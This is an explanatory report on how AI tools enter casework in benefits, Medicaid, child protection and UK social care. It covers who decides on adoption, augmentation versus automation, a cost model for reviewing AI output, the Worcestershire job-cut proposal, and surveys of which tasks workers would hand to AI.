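# How frontline workers in human services can shape what AI does in their jobs

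## Casework and the points at which AI enters it

Human-service organisations are public, non-profit and private bodies that assess, support or make decisions about individual people. They include benefits offices, child welfare agencies, council social care departments, job counselling services and mental health clinics. Their frontline workers (caseworkers, social workers, eligibility workers, counsellors) do casework, which means they take one person's or family's case from first contact through assessment, decision, support and recording to review.

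Some of these organisations have used predictive risk models since the 2010s. These models score a case by the estimated chance of a later event, such as a court removing a child from home. A second kind of tool, which drafts notes, summarises files and answers questions about policy, arrived after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For each task, somebody decides whether the software will help the worker or do the task instead. How much say frontline workers have in that choice depends a good deal on who makes it and when.

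### A benefits case and a child protection case

In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food assistance scheme, for example, a household applies online, by post or at a local office. An eligibility worker interviews the applicant about who lives in the home, what they earn and what they pay in rent, then checks the answers against wage slips and government databases. The worker applies the programme's rules, sets a monthly amount or refuses the application, and sends a notice of the decision, which the household can appeal. Federal rules normally allow 30 days for all this. Afterwards the household reports changes, such as a new job, and the worker adjusts the benefit. The household must usually recertify, or prove its eligibility again, after six or twelve months. Separately, state reviewers recheck a sample of cases, and their findings are used to calculate the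 state's payment error rate.

A child protection case starts when someone worried about a child, such as a teacher, nurse or neighbour, calls a hotline. A screener then decides whether the agency will investigate. US agencies handle four million such calls a year, according to *Better Together* (2025), which describes a field experiment with hundreds of social workers. An investigator visits the home, talks to the child and the parents, and judges whether the child is in danger now and how likely later harm is. The agency then closes the case, offers the family help, or asks a court to remove the child. If the case stays open, a caseworker writes a plan, makes visits, arranges treatment or housing help, and records every contact. A supervisor or judge periodically reviews progress.

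A SNAP case and a child protection investigation go through much the same stages, but rules determine far more of the SNAP case, such as the income limit. No statute can specify how an investigator should interpret a six-year-old going quiet when her stepfather comes into the room. SNAP workers also have to use some judgment, though. People who buy and cook food together generally count as one household, and a worker has to decide whether two brothers who share a kitchen count as one.

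### Discretion, and where computers move it

Discretion is the freedom that rules leave a worker to judge what a particular case needs. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the standard account of it in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). He argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out, because they have conflicting goals and too little time to meet demand. They ration their help by making some clients wait, sorting people into types, and going to real trouble for a few. Over thousands of cases, those habits become the policy that the public experiences. Lipsky saw harm as well as good in this discretion, which lets a caseworker accept a late document but also lose patience with a client she dislikes.

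The Dutch public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in 2002 that computers were moving this discretion from frontline officials to system designers, using Dutch student grants and traffic fines as examples. At first, an official decides each case from the file. Later, the official fills in fields on a screen and the software steers the result, which they called screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software handles the case from start to finish, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. The system's designers decide how to read an unclear rule, and their choice applies to everyone. The argument concerned agencies that make large numbers of formal decisions, so it fits SNAP far better than it fits a home visit.

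AI reaches further into social work than it used to. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes dozens of English councils piloting tools that record an assessment meeting and summarise it into a standardised template. Whoever chose the template's headings has already made a small part of the social worker's judgement. The designers may work outside the agency. In Arkansas, an algorithm that determined home-care benefits took choices away from caseworkers without passing them to anyone else in the agency. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over the algorithm, told Axios in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on its staff who could explain how it worked.

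### How far AI has entered

Augmentation means that AI helps with a task, but a worker still does it or makes the final judgement. Automation means that AI completes the task without a worker doing or checking each instance. Agencies often promise a "human in the loop", a rule that a person must review or approve what AI produces before it takes effect. This review also takes staff time.

Michigan's MiCARA looks for errors in SNAP cases before approval. It is augmentation if the state's description is accurate, because officials say the eligibility specialist remains responsible for every decision (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). Within three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and identified $150,000 in potential errors, a little under nine dollars a case. The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. Automation does not require AI. In Medicaid, the US health coverage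 programme for people on low incomes, 44 states have systems that automatically close a case if no renewal information has arrived by about the due date (Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues, 2026, *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*).

The same survey gives the most reliable American count of AI use. Officials from 49 states and the District of Columbia responded, and 22 of these 50 programmes used AI in January 2026, 15 of them for eligibility and enrolment. For SNAP, the American Public Human Services Association (APHSA), which represents state and local agencies, ran a survey with the Urban Institute in May and June 2026. APHSA's *State strategies to improve SNAP payment accuracy* reports that 32 of 39 states (82%) were using or considering AI or automation to reduce payment errors. That figure overstates AI use because it includes plans and ordinary automation.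 Sixteen states were implementing tools that flag high-risk cases, but this count is also uncertain because 21 states said in the same survey that they already used predictive analytics to identify such cases, which seems to be much the same thing.

In the UK, the most visible tool is AI transcription software, which records a conversation and drafts notes or assessments from it. By early 2026, 85 local authorities were using it in social care, according to the charity CARE's summary of research by the Ada Lovelace Institute.

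| Point in the case | What the AI does | Extent in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Answers questions on Medicaid websites | 13 states | Brooks and colleagues |
| Assessment | Extracts data, such as income, from uploaded documents | 5 states | Brooks and colleagues |
| Assessment | Finds policy information for eligibility workers | 7 states | Brooks and colleagues |
| Decision | Flags high-risk SNAP cases for extra review | 16 of 39 states | APHSA |
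| Recording | Transcribes Medicaid caseworkers' notes and hearings | 2 states | Brooks and colleagues |
| Recording | Transcribes social care conversations | 85 UK local authorities | CARE |
| Updating | Enrols newborns or collects new contact details | 2 states | Brooks and colleagues |

US child protection has moved more slowly on risk scoring. Most agencies still assess risk with manual tools, according to *Modernizing child welfare technology* (2026), a brief in which the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) makes the case for predictive models. *Using AI to Improve Child Welfare*, Schwartz's report based on a roundtable of agency leaders, researchers and practitioners, describes more modest tools that answer policy questions, pull together long case histories, and help with documentation and training.

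Workers also seem to use a good deal of AI that no agency has bought. Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,179 US social workers for *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* and found that 63.5% used AI in their current role. Yet 337 respondents said their department used none, and only 59 said it used AI in most of its processes. ChatGPT and other OpenAI products were by far the most common tools. The sample leans towards clinical mental health, so the percentages may not apply to a benefits office.

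### Why now

Under the US tax and spending law of July 2025, known as H.R. 1 or the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, and Blake cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could owe money at that year's rates. From January 2027, the law also imposes work requirements on adults covered by the Medicaid expansion and makes states renew most of them every six months. An office that now renews their coverage once a year will have to process twice as many renewals for the same people and check their work status too. Allison Buffett of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Axios that some of the time-consuming tasks are going to AI instead of government workers. Of the 39 states in APHSA's survey,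 22 had also increased staffing or were considering it, although 16 named a hiring freeze or cut as a possible result of the new costs.

In the UK the pressure comes from vacancies and council budgets. About one in ten adult social worker jobs in England was vacant, according to a figure cited in *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025). In the British Association of Social Workers' survey *State of Social Work* (2026), 73.64% of respondents put funding among the profession's biggest challenges. Administrative work gives practitioners their own reason to want help. The Local Government Association's *Employer standards survey for registered social workers and social care workers 2026* (2026) asked social workers whether their role was free of administrative duties that do little or nothing for clients. The average score was 47 out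 of 100 in adult services and 39 in mental health, among the lowest in the survey.

### Who decides what

Adopting AI takes a series of decisions. The *Government AI Landscape Analysis* (2026) from Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, makes the same point about US states and places most of them early in the process. Six decisions recur, though their order varies.

1. Defining the problem. Legislators, ministers and agency heads normally do this, and their definition shapes the tool. SNAP's main error rate covers overpayments and underpayments but leaves out eligible families whom the state wrongly refused. A state that buys software to lower the rate can succeed while those families go without. Agencies do sometimes ask their workers at this point: 27 of 38 states told APHSA that they were interviewing staff or running staff reviews to find improvements.

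2. Buying. Senior managers and procurement officers choose a product, with money that politicians provide. In Florida, Republican legislative leaders added $4 million for an AI contract to the budget on a Sunday, with the full vote expected that Friday, as Garcia, in *Florida may hire an AI vendor*, reported. That left caseworkers five days to hear of it. Federal officials may have a say as well; the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan wants to know whether the state obtained federal approval for its SNAP tool, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). Price narrows the options. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* describes customised tools as too expensive for many care providers.

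3. Configuring. The vendor's engineers and the agency's IT and policy staff decide what counts as an inconsistency, how high a risk score must be before a worker sees it, and which headings a note contains. Much of this happens inside contractors. States are paying Deloitte and other companies millions to change their eligibility systems for the new law, as Liss and Pradhan (2026), in *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*, reported. Peterborough council went another way: its staff built an assistant, Hey Geraldine, around the knowledge of one experienced occupational therapist.

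4. Piloting. Service managers usually pick the teams and the measures. Swindon council's pilot in adult social care cut the time to write up an assessment from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The assessment conversation itself fell from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The department presents both as savings, but the second is time with the client, and the announcement gives no measure of whether the assessments were as good.

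5. Rolling out. Senior managers set the date, the training, the checks and whether use is compulsory. England's first national guidance on AI in social care, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), published jointly with the health department, is non-statutory, so it leaves these choices with councils and care providers.

6. Setting staffing and caseloads. Agency directors and elected politicians decide this, usually as part of the budget.

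The last decision, how to use the time AI saves, can come very early. *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (Eichler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Worcestershire County Council, which faces a £98 million budget gap, was consulting on removing 22 full-time equivalent posts in social care, with AI picking up administrative work. Social workers would use a transcription tool that could free 20% to 30% of their time. The union Unison called the posts critical to safeguarding. The council's deputy leader said that AI was a way of transforming services, not of removing staff. Whoever sets staffing decides whether an hour saved on notes goes to clients, a larger caseload or a smaller payroll.

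### Degrees of participation

Worker participation ranges from hearing about a decision to being able to stop it. The lowest degree is information, where management tells workers what it plans. In consultation, management asks for workers' views and then decides alone. A joint decision needs the agreement of both sides, so workers can shape the content. A veto lets workers or their representatives block a plan, but not write a better one.

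Most of the social workers in Borah and colleagues' survey had little or no say in decisions about adopting AI. Of the 1,093 who answered the question, 42.1% had no role in these decisions and 25% gave input without a final say. Another 9% had limited authority, and 23.9% called themselves key decision-makers. That last figure probably overstates employees' influence, because 256 people in the full sample were self-employed, mostly in private practice, and could presumably choose their own software.

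Workers can influence more before an agency signs a contract than after the software is in use. Before signing, they can dispute the agency's view of the problem, propose a different tool or ask for none. They can also press for contract terms that let the agency find out why the software flagged a case, let staff change templates, and let the agency leave without losing its records. Many developers treat the workings of their products as proprietary, so an agency that did not secure an explanation when it bought the tool may find it hard to get one later. After rollout, the agency has spent the money, staff have learned the system, and posts may have been cut because of it. Workers can still correct drafts, disregard flags and ask for a different threshold, but they have mostly lost the chance to influence whether the agency uses the tool.

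When workers influence an AI tool early, nobody yet knows how it will work in a real case. The practitioners who advised Haider and colleagues had used such tools at work, so they could raise a specific worry, that AI misses what a client leaves unsaid. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to change before anyone understands its effects, and that change has become expensive by the time they do. A pilot is the one step at which workers have some experience with the tool and the agency can still abandon it, provided the agency has not already included the expected savings in its budget.

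## How augmentation differs from automation in casework

The same software can augment one task and automate another. When a social worker records a home visit and a transcription tool drafts the assessment, the tool automates the typing. It also augments the assessment, as long as the social worker still reads and corrects the draft and decides what the family needs. A manager can therefore call the tool augmentation while a typist calls it automation, and both can be right.

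### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists analyse this with the task model. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) treat production as a set of tasks, each of which an employer can give to people or machines. They use "displacement" for automation taking a task away from people, and "reinstatement" for technology creating new tasks that people do better than machines. Automation also makes the service cheaper to produce, so the employer may produce more of it and need more people for the remaining tasks. Demand for workers depends on the relative size of these effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute three decades of slow US employment growth to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

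The law and the local economy largely determine how many people apply to a benefits office, and legislators set its budget. Making the service cheaper does not bring in more applicants. An imaginary office might handle 1,000 Medicaid renewals a month at an hour each. A tool that reads wage slips cuts the time to 45 minutes, which frees 250 staff hours a month. If the switch to six-monthly renewals then doubles the number of renewals, the office needs 1,500 hours a month, half as many again as before it bought the tool, even though the tool works as promised.

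### Expert and inexpert tasks

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on a job also depends on whether automation removes its expert tasks or its inexpert ones. If it removes the inexpert tasks, the job becomes more specialised, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so employment can grow while pay falls.

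Their main example compares two kinds of American clerk. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them the problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, these clerks' average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost their pricing and record-keeping calculations and kept the counting and shelving. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

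To see whether this held more widely, Autor and Thompson compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to identify the tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They scored a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. They then matched the scores to pay and employment in 303 occupations and found the same pattern. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) estimate that wages rose 18% for each standard deviation increase in the expertise an occupation required.

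A task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Autor and Thompson mention proofreading, which is a chore for a professor and a core skill for an editorial assistant. Writing up meetings is a similar task in a social care team. A social worker needs her training to decide what belongs in the record, but not to type it. For an administrator who takes the minutes at child protection meetings, producing an accurate record may be the most skilled part of the job. A transcription tool would make the social worker's job more specialised, and could leave the administrator with less skilled tasks or no job.

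The theory needs some adjustment for public services. Pay scales and union agreements set many caseworkers' wages, so a change in the expertise a job needs may show up first in its grade or entry requirements. Autor and Thompson also assume that demand for an occupation's output grows more than proportionately as its price falls. They acknowledge that limited demand for bookkeeping may also explain why the number of accounting clerks fell. Limited demand seems the more likely cause of job losses in an agency with a fixed budget and a caseload it does not control.

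Autor has since joined Acemoglu and Simon Johnson in arguing for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) sort technologies into five types: those that make workers faster at what they already do, improve existing machines, automate tasks, let less expert workers do expert tasks, or create new tasks. They consider only the last type unambiguously pro-worker, so augmenting people's work is not guaranteed to benefit them.

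They illustrate this with two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides anybody who can use a screwdriver through a repair, step by step. The other suggests tests to a trained mechanic and fills in the paperwork. A person does the repair in both cases, but only the second tool requires someone who understands aircraft. An agency could likewise keep a human in the loop on every case while reducing the caseworker's job to reading out questions and pressing "approve".

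Other economists doubt that the category is very useful. Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, complained that after reading the paper he still did not know what the term meant. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up his critique and adds that technology's effects on jobs are messy and depend on millions of business decisions, which no policy plan can direct. This is a serious objection to a national policy, but it has less force when one agency is choosing one tool. The agency can list the tasks the tool will take over and see whose jobs consist mainly of those tasks.

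### When review is worth the time

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to be more effective at collaborating than at automating in many jobs, because it has to be almost flawless to automate a task but only useful to assist with one. How close to flawless it has to be depends on the task. A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates this.

Let r be the minutes a worker spends reviewing one piece of AI output, and p the chance that the output contains an error. Let d be the share of errors that the review catches, and c the cost of an uncaught error, in minutes of somebody's time. Under automation nobody reviews anything, and the average cost per item is pc. With review, the agency pays for the worker's time and for the errors she misses, which comes to r + p(1 − d)c. Review is cheaper when

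r + p(1 − d)c < pc, which simplifies to r < pdc.

The right-hand side, pdc, is the average time that review saves by preventing errors. If review takes longer than that, the agency saves time by skipping it.

| | Case note | Appointment reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Review time, r | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Chance of an error, p | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Share of errors caught, d | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Cost of an uncaught error, c | 300 minutes | 20 minutes |
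| Average cost with automation, pc | 30 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Average cost with review, r + p(1 − d)c | 16 minutes | 1.02 minutes |
| Longest review worth doing, pdc | 24 minutes | 0.18 minutes |

Reviewing the case note saves 14 minutes on average. Reviewing the reminder takes a minute and prevents about 11 seconds of trouble. Over 1,000 reminders, the agency would lose 17 hours with review and 3 hours 20 minutes without it.

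Both answers depend heavily on the inputs. The 20 minutes for a wrong reminder assume that somebody just rebooks the appointment. If a missed appointment makes the office close the case, and the family has to apply again, the error might take 300 minutes to fix. A review of up to 2.7 minutes would then be worth doing. For the case note, automation takes less total time once the error rate falls below about 4%. So the argument for checking notes gets weaker as AI improves, unless the remaining errors take longer to fix. A 1% chance of an error that takes 3,000 minutes to fix justifies as much review as a 10% chance of one that takes 300.

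The quality of the review matters too. If a worker skims the case note in two minutes and catches 30% of errors, the average total time is 23 minutes per note. That is less than with no review, but seven minutes more than with a careful one. An agency that looks only at review time would conclude that skimming saves eight minutes per note.

### What frontline workers know about p, d and c

A vendor can count how many words its software gets wrong in test recordings, but it is harder to know which words matter. In Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*, the social worker Keirron Goffe gave the example of a tool that changed "the family is now a risk" to "the family is not a risk". This would count as one small error, but a social worker would know that a colleague might read that sentence at the weekend and decide not to visit. Goffe said that a pause, an accent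 or an internet glitch can cause such mistakes, so the chance of one also depends on where the conversation takes place and who is talking.

Frontline workers are often the best placed to spot errors in an AI-drafted case note. A false sentence about a family can read well, and a manager who was not at the meeting has little reason to question it. The social worker who was there may remember what the mother said, at least if she reads the draft the same day. Camden Council's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* says that in Camden, in London, a practitioner checks the output of Magic Notes, a transcription tool made by the company Beam, before it goes into the case record. It also says that Beam deletes the recording after a month. After that, anyone who doubts a note can check it only against memory.

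Workers' estimates can still be wrong. People cannot count the errors they failed to notice, so a team may believe it catches 80% of errors when it catches half. The agency can check the rate by having a second person compare a sample of approved notes with the recordings. Staff who fear for their jobs have a reason to overstate c, and managers with a budget gap have a reason to understate it. Quality reviewers see patterns across thousands of cases that no single caseworker sees. Even so, people who configure the system without a caseworker present are likely to get c badly wrong, because they do not see what happens to a family after a mistake.

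### What the model leaves out

Using an average error rate to decide which checks to keep can be unfair to some clients. Suppose a better transcription tool makes errors in 4% of case notes. Under the earlier assumptions, the longest review worth doing is 9.6 minutes, so the agency stops its ten-minute checks. But suppose the error rate is 2% for four-fifths of clients and 12% for the rest, who speak with accents the software handles badly. A check of nearly 29 minutes would be worthwhile for that second group, so the agency has followed the formula correctly but dropped the check for the people who need it most.

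The formula also leaves out a client's claim to deal with a person. Someone explaining why she left a violent partner may want a human being to hear it, however accurate the software is. A refused applicant may want to argue with someone who can change the decision, and several governments that automated benefit decisions learned how important that is. The time clients spend correcting mistakes counts only if the agency chooses to include it in c.

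Skills change over time, but the model treats d as fixed. Social workers often work out what they think of a visit by writing it up. A new recruit who has only ever edited drafts may be worse at spotting what a draft has missed, so d could fall over the years without anyone intending it. It could also rise if the agency uses some of the saved time for supervision and training.

An agency can estimate how many minutes it takes to correct a wrong address, but it can't sensibly measure the harm to a child who stays in a dangerous home that way. For decisions like that, it needs a rule about who makes them. The formula is more useful for the hundreds of small tasks around those decisions.

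### Two AI tools for benefits caseworkers

An AI tool for food assistance shows how augmentation can differ from automation. In May 2026, Code for America announced the SNAP Policy Navigator, which it is developing with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A caseworker types in a question, such as how a change in a client's income affects her benefits. The tool answers in plain language, cites the regulation or manual it used, and suggests next steps. According to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026), Jana Rhyu of Code for America said the user "gets clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility".

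The citations should make review quicker, because the worker can open the rule and read it. But knowing the rules is a large part of an eligibility worker's expertise. In the terms of Acemoglu and colleagues, the tool looks like a leveller, because it lets a new recruit answer questions that used to go to a colleague with fifteen years' experience. That would help both the recruit and a short-staffed office. The experienced colleague might get fewer interruptions, or might find that the agency values her knowledge less. She is also the person most likely to notice a wrong answer. Code for America plans further tools to help caseworkers review eligibility documents and draft letters to clients, so the question of how these tools affect the value of workers' expertise will come up for other parts of the job.

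New York City is instead testing a tool that checks the worker's cases. Stratman reported in *NYC using AI to help administer SNAP food-assistance benefits* that it looks for mismatches in a case's calculations so that the worker can make changes before submitting it. About 70 staff were trying it in June 2026 to find unintended consequences before a wider rollout. The worker still uses her knowledge of the rules and gets help with arithmetic, so the tool comes closer to removing an inexpert task. City officials developed it with the consulting firm McKinsey and planned to bring the work in-house when that contract ended. If caseworkers report that the tool flags the wrong things, in-house staff should find it easier to change what it flags.

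Workers who use a tool like this lose time to false alarms. Suppose ten out of 100 cases contain an error. The tool flags 30 cases, including six of the ten, and a worker needs ten minutes to check each flag, or 300 minutes in all. If each error would have taken an hour to correct later, catching six saves 360 minutes, so the office gains only 60 minutes. If the tool flags 60 cases to find the same six errors, checking them takes 600 minutes and the office loses 240. The 70 testers are in a good position to count the false alarms and the time spent checking them.

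New cost-sharing for states with high SNAP error rates starts in October 2027 (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*). To avoid it, a state might accept many more false alarms than its caseworkers would. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems, without knowing how often the flags are right. Those flags may also burden clients. A finance executive quoted by Blake pointed out that states could cut spending through stricter verification, which makes benefits harder to get even for people who qualify. If a caseworker answers every flag by asking for another wage slip, the applicant has to spend the time that the caseworker would have spent on review.

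Some errors start well before the calculation. New York City Council (2025) investigated the city's benefits offices and found that duplicate applications, software problems and inadequate training contributed to rejections and delays. A tool that checks calculations will not fix inadequate training. The city's wider project also includes automation. The City Record's *IT Consulting for SNAP Payment Error Rate (CAP) Reduction* (2026) mentions robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive steps in other programs. A caseworker could find that one part of the project helps her while another does some of her work without her.

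### Twenty-two posts in Worcestershire

Worcestershire County Council's proposal to cut 22 social care posts shows how one AI tool can augment some jobs while helping to remove others. Eichler reported that the posts are in both children's and adult services, and that the transcription tool, Beam Notes, turns meetings into structured reports. The tool augments the work of a social worker who keeps her job and saves the promised 20% to 30% of her time, but for someone who loses an administrative post because of it, the practical effect is the same as automation.

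Dividing the 22 posts by the share of time each social worker saves shows whether the numbers are of the right size. If everyone works the same full-time hours, 22 posts equal all the time freed for 110 social workers who each save 20% of their week, or for about 73 who each save 30%.

These figures hold only if the estimated saving already allows for the time social workers spend checking the drafts. If it does not, and checking takes up half the saving, the council needs the freed time of 220 social workers at the lower estimate and 147 at the higher one. The freed time must also be paid time, and in the earlier dispute a Unison organiser said that members worked many hours beyond their contracts. If a social worker does 42 hours on a 37-hour contract and the tool saves her 7.4, the first five hours saved only end her unpaid overtime, and the council gains 2.4. With 110 such social workers,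 it gains 264 hours, or about seven posts.

Adam Kent, the council's deputy leader, denied that the aim was to remove staff and said that AI would improve productivity and accuracy. The council plans to cut the equivalent of 100 jobs overall. Its budget gap gives it a strong argument, because English councils must by law balance their budgets. If it keeps these 22 posts, it has to find the money elsewhere, possibly from spending on social workers. The council has also used AI on simpler work. *AI helps Worcestershire CC process 2,500 bus pass applications* (Lepone, 2026) describes a task where mistakes are usually much easier to correct than in a safeguarding case.

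Unison said it was deeply concerned about automation replacing humans. Its claim that the posts are critical to safeguarding is plausible if the people in them do more than produce documents. An administrator who phones a school for a missing report may be the first to hear that a child has not been there for a week. A transcription tool does not make those calls, so social workers would have to make them, using some of the time the tool had saved. Whether this happens in Worcestershire depends on what those 22 jobs involve, which the people doing them can describe best.

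Nationally, Unison has not opposed such tools in principle. The Morning Star reported that Christina McAnea, then the union's general secretary, said AI could help staff concentrate on the more demanding parts of their jobs but must not become an excuse to cut roles. In Autor and Thompson's theory, these two outcomes tend to occur together, because when software removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people do it. Letting staff concentrate on demanding work without cutting roles therefore takes a deliberate decision about staffing.

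### Who gets the time

Other councils have presented similar savings as a gain for clients. Potter (2026), in *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually*, reports that figure for Lancashire County Council, equivalent to about 117 full-time posts at 37 hours a week, along with more face-to-face time for residents. Microsoft quotes the council's director of digital as saying the aim was to give staff more time to build relationships and deliver care. In Kent, 29 practitioners who piloted Magic Notes saved an average of seven hours a week each, according to a blog post by Beam that the trade body techUK (2025) published. That is 19% of a 37-hour week, close to Worcestershire's lower estimate. However, the 29 practitioners may not be typical, and both accounts come from companies that sell the tools.

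If the Lancashire and Kent figures are right, the tools can free a useful amount of time. The figures do not show whether workers used that time for longer visits, took on larger caseloads or stopped working unpaid overtime, though practitioners in Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* said the tool had improved their work with people. A council would have to record contact time, caseloads and posts before and after the rollout to know whether the time went to clients. Frontline workers have good reason to ask for those figures at the start of a pilot, because the council cannot collect the "before" measurements later.

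Social workers also need some of the time a tool saves to review its output. If a council cuts posts to match the full saving, they lose that time. In the case note example, they would probably skim each note for two minutes instead of reviewing it for ten. The council would still describe the tool as augmentation, and social workers would still approve every note, but they would miss 70% of the errors instead of 20%.

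## Interviews, surveys and design workshops with caseworkers

An eligibility worker who is thinking of interviews may say she does not want AI in her job, while a colleague who is thinking of filing may say he does. To learn where its staff would draw the line between augmentation and automation, an agency therefore has to ask about particular tasks. The usual method is participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help to design it.

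In a full project, the agency or a researcher lists the tasks in the job, and workers rate how much of each one they would hand over to AI. The workers then sketch possible uses, a developer builds a rough prototype, and workers try it on real cases. Finally, the agency revises the tool or drops it. Many projects stop well before that last step.

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces design workshops to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s who wanted workers to have more control over the technology in their jobs. In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard helped members of the Iron and Metal Workers' Union study the planning systems their employers were buying, so that they could make their own demands. In the Utopia project of the early 1980s, Swedish and Danish researchers built mock-ups of newspaper layout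 equipment from cardboard and paper, and typographers acted out a day's work with them before anyone wrote the software. Pelle Ehn, one of those researchers, later wrote that they had deliberately sided with workers and their organisations. Universities and software companies have since adopted the workshops and mock-ups, mostly without the unions. Caseworkers now usually attend as individuals, with no organisation to support them if nothing comes of the workshop.

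### Rating tasks one by one

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. They took tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept only those that people can do at a computer, which excludes home visits. Workers described their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated only tasks they knew. For each task, they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether losing it might threaten their job, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do it if the system could do it completely.

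On 46.1% of the 844 tasks, the average answer was above 3. People who were open to automating a task most often said it would free their time for more valuable work, which assumes that their employer would let them keep the time. The survey included only 11 people who interview applicants for government programmes, too few to describe that job. But some of the tasks people most wanted to automate resemble work in a benefits office. Court and licence clerks rated telling people when to appear in court 4.33 on average, and compliance officers rated writing letters about licensing decisions and appeals 4.25. Travel clerks rated contacting customers about changed bookings only 1.67, though the task looks much the same to an outsider.

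Workers also rated how much of their own involvement a task would need, from 1 (the AI works alone) through 3 (an equal partnership) to 5 (the AI cannot work without the worker). Fifty-two AI experts answered the same questions based on what AI could do in early 2025. On 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The correlation between how much workers wanted AI to do a task and how well the experts thought it could was only 0.17. An agency that chooses tasks for AI based on what the software can do will therefore often pick ones that its staff would rather keep.

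The ranking of tasks is less reliable than it appears. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for raters' education, experience, attitudes to AI and similar differences, only about 5% of the remaining variation in ratings lay between tasks. Most of the rest was disagreement among people rating the same task. Averaging reduces this problem, but each task had only about seven or eight raters, so chance differences between them would still account for around 70% of the variation in the average scores. The researchers regard the 5% as reflecting real differences between tasks. The figure rose to about 40% among the 238 tasks with the clearest ratings, but they had chosen those tasks partly because the raters agreed, which in itself raises the figure.

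For an agency, the disagreement may be more useful than the ranking. Suppose twelve caseworkers rate the drafting of decision letters. The average is 3 if nobody feels strongly and all twelve answer 3, but it is also 3 if the team is split, with six answering 1 and six answering 5. Perhaps the six who answered 1 deal with appeals and know the harm a careless sentence in a letter can do. The agency can show the team the full spread and ask people at both ends to explain their answers. The objectors won't necessarily be the long-serving staff. In the national survey, people with more than ten years' experience wanted slightly more automation than those with one or two.

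The wording of the question also affects the answers. A caseworker who imagines a tool that does the task completely can give case notes a 5 and still refuse a real tool that writes "not a risk" when she said "now a risk". An agency could ask the question twice, once about a perfect tool and once about one that makes a mistake in every tenth note. The difference between the two answers would show how much of the resistance better software could remove.

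### The parts of the job that people like

Tasks that are easy to automate can also be among the reasons people stay in a job. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers about 171 tasks, using 33 questions such as whether the task gave them freedom or only satisfied bureaucracy. They compared tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up with tasks that it probably could not. The first group scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the second scored higher on emotional awareness, meeting people in person and building relationships.

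That is only partly reassuring for casework. Much of the work consists of relationships, but community and social service was also one of the sectors where workers tended to feel positive about the tasks AI could do. A social worker may dislike filling in a form but enjoy writing a good assessment, and the same transcription tool can take over both. The two surveys are compatible because Shao and colleagues asked which tasks workers wanted to hand over, while Ranjit and colleagues looked at how workers felt about the tasks AI could take over.

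The findings for social services are weaker than the sample suggests, because most of the ratings came from an AI model. The researchers expanded the set from 171 tasks to 10,131 by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answer as a worker or a developer. The human survey covered 12 sectors and the results cover 19, so the social service figures appear to rest on simulated answers. Human and simulated ratings agreed on all of the seven main differences except creativity. The researchers report that adding the model as an extra rater made the ratings more consistent, but nearly three-quarters of that improvement appeared even when they shuffled the model's answers at random.

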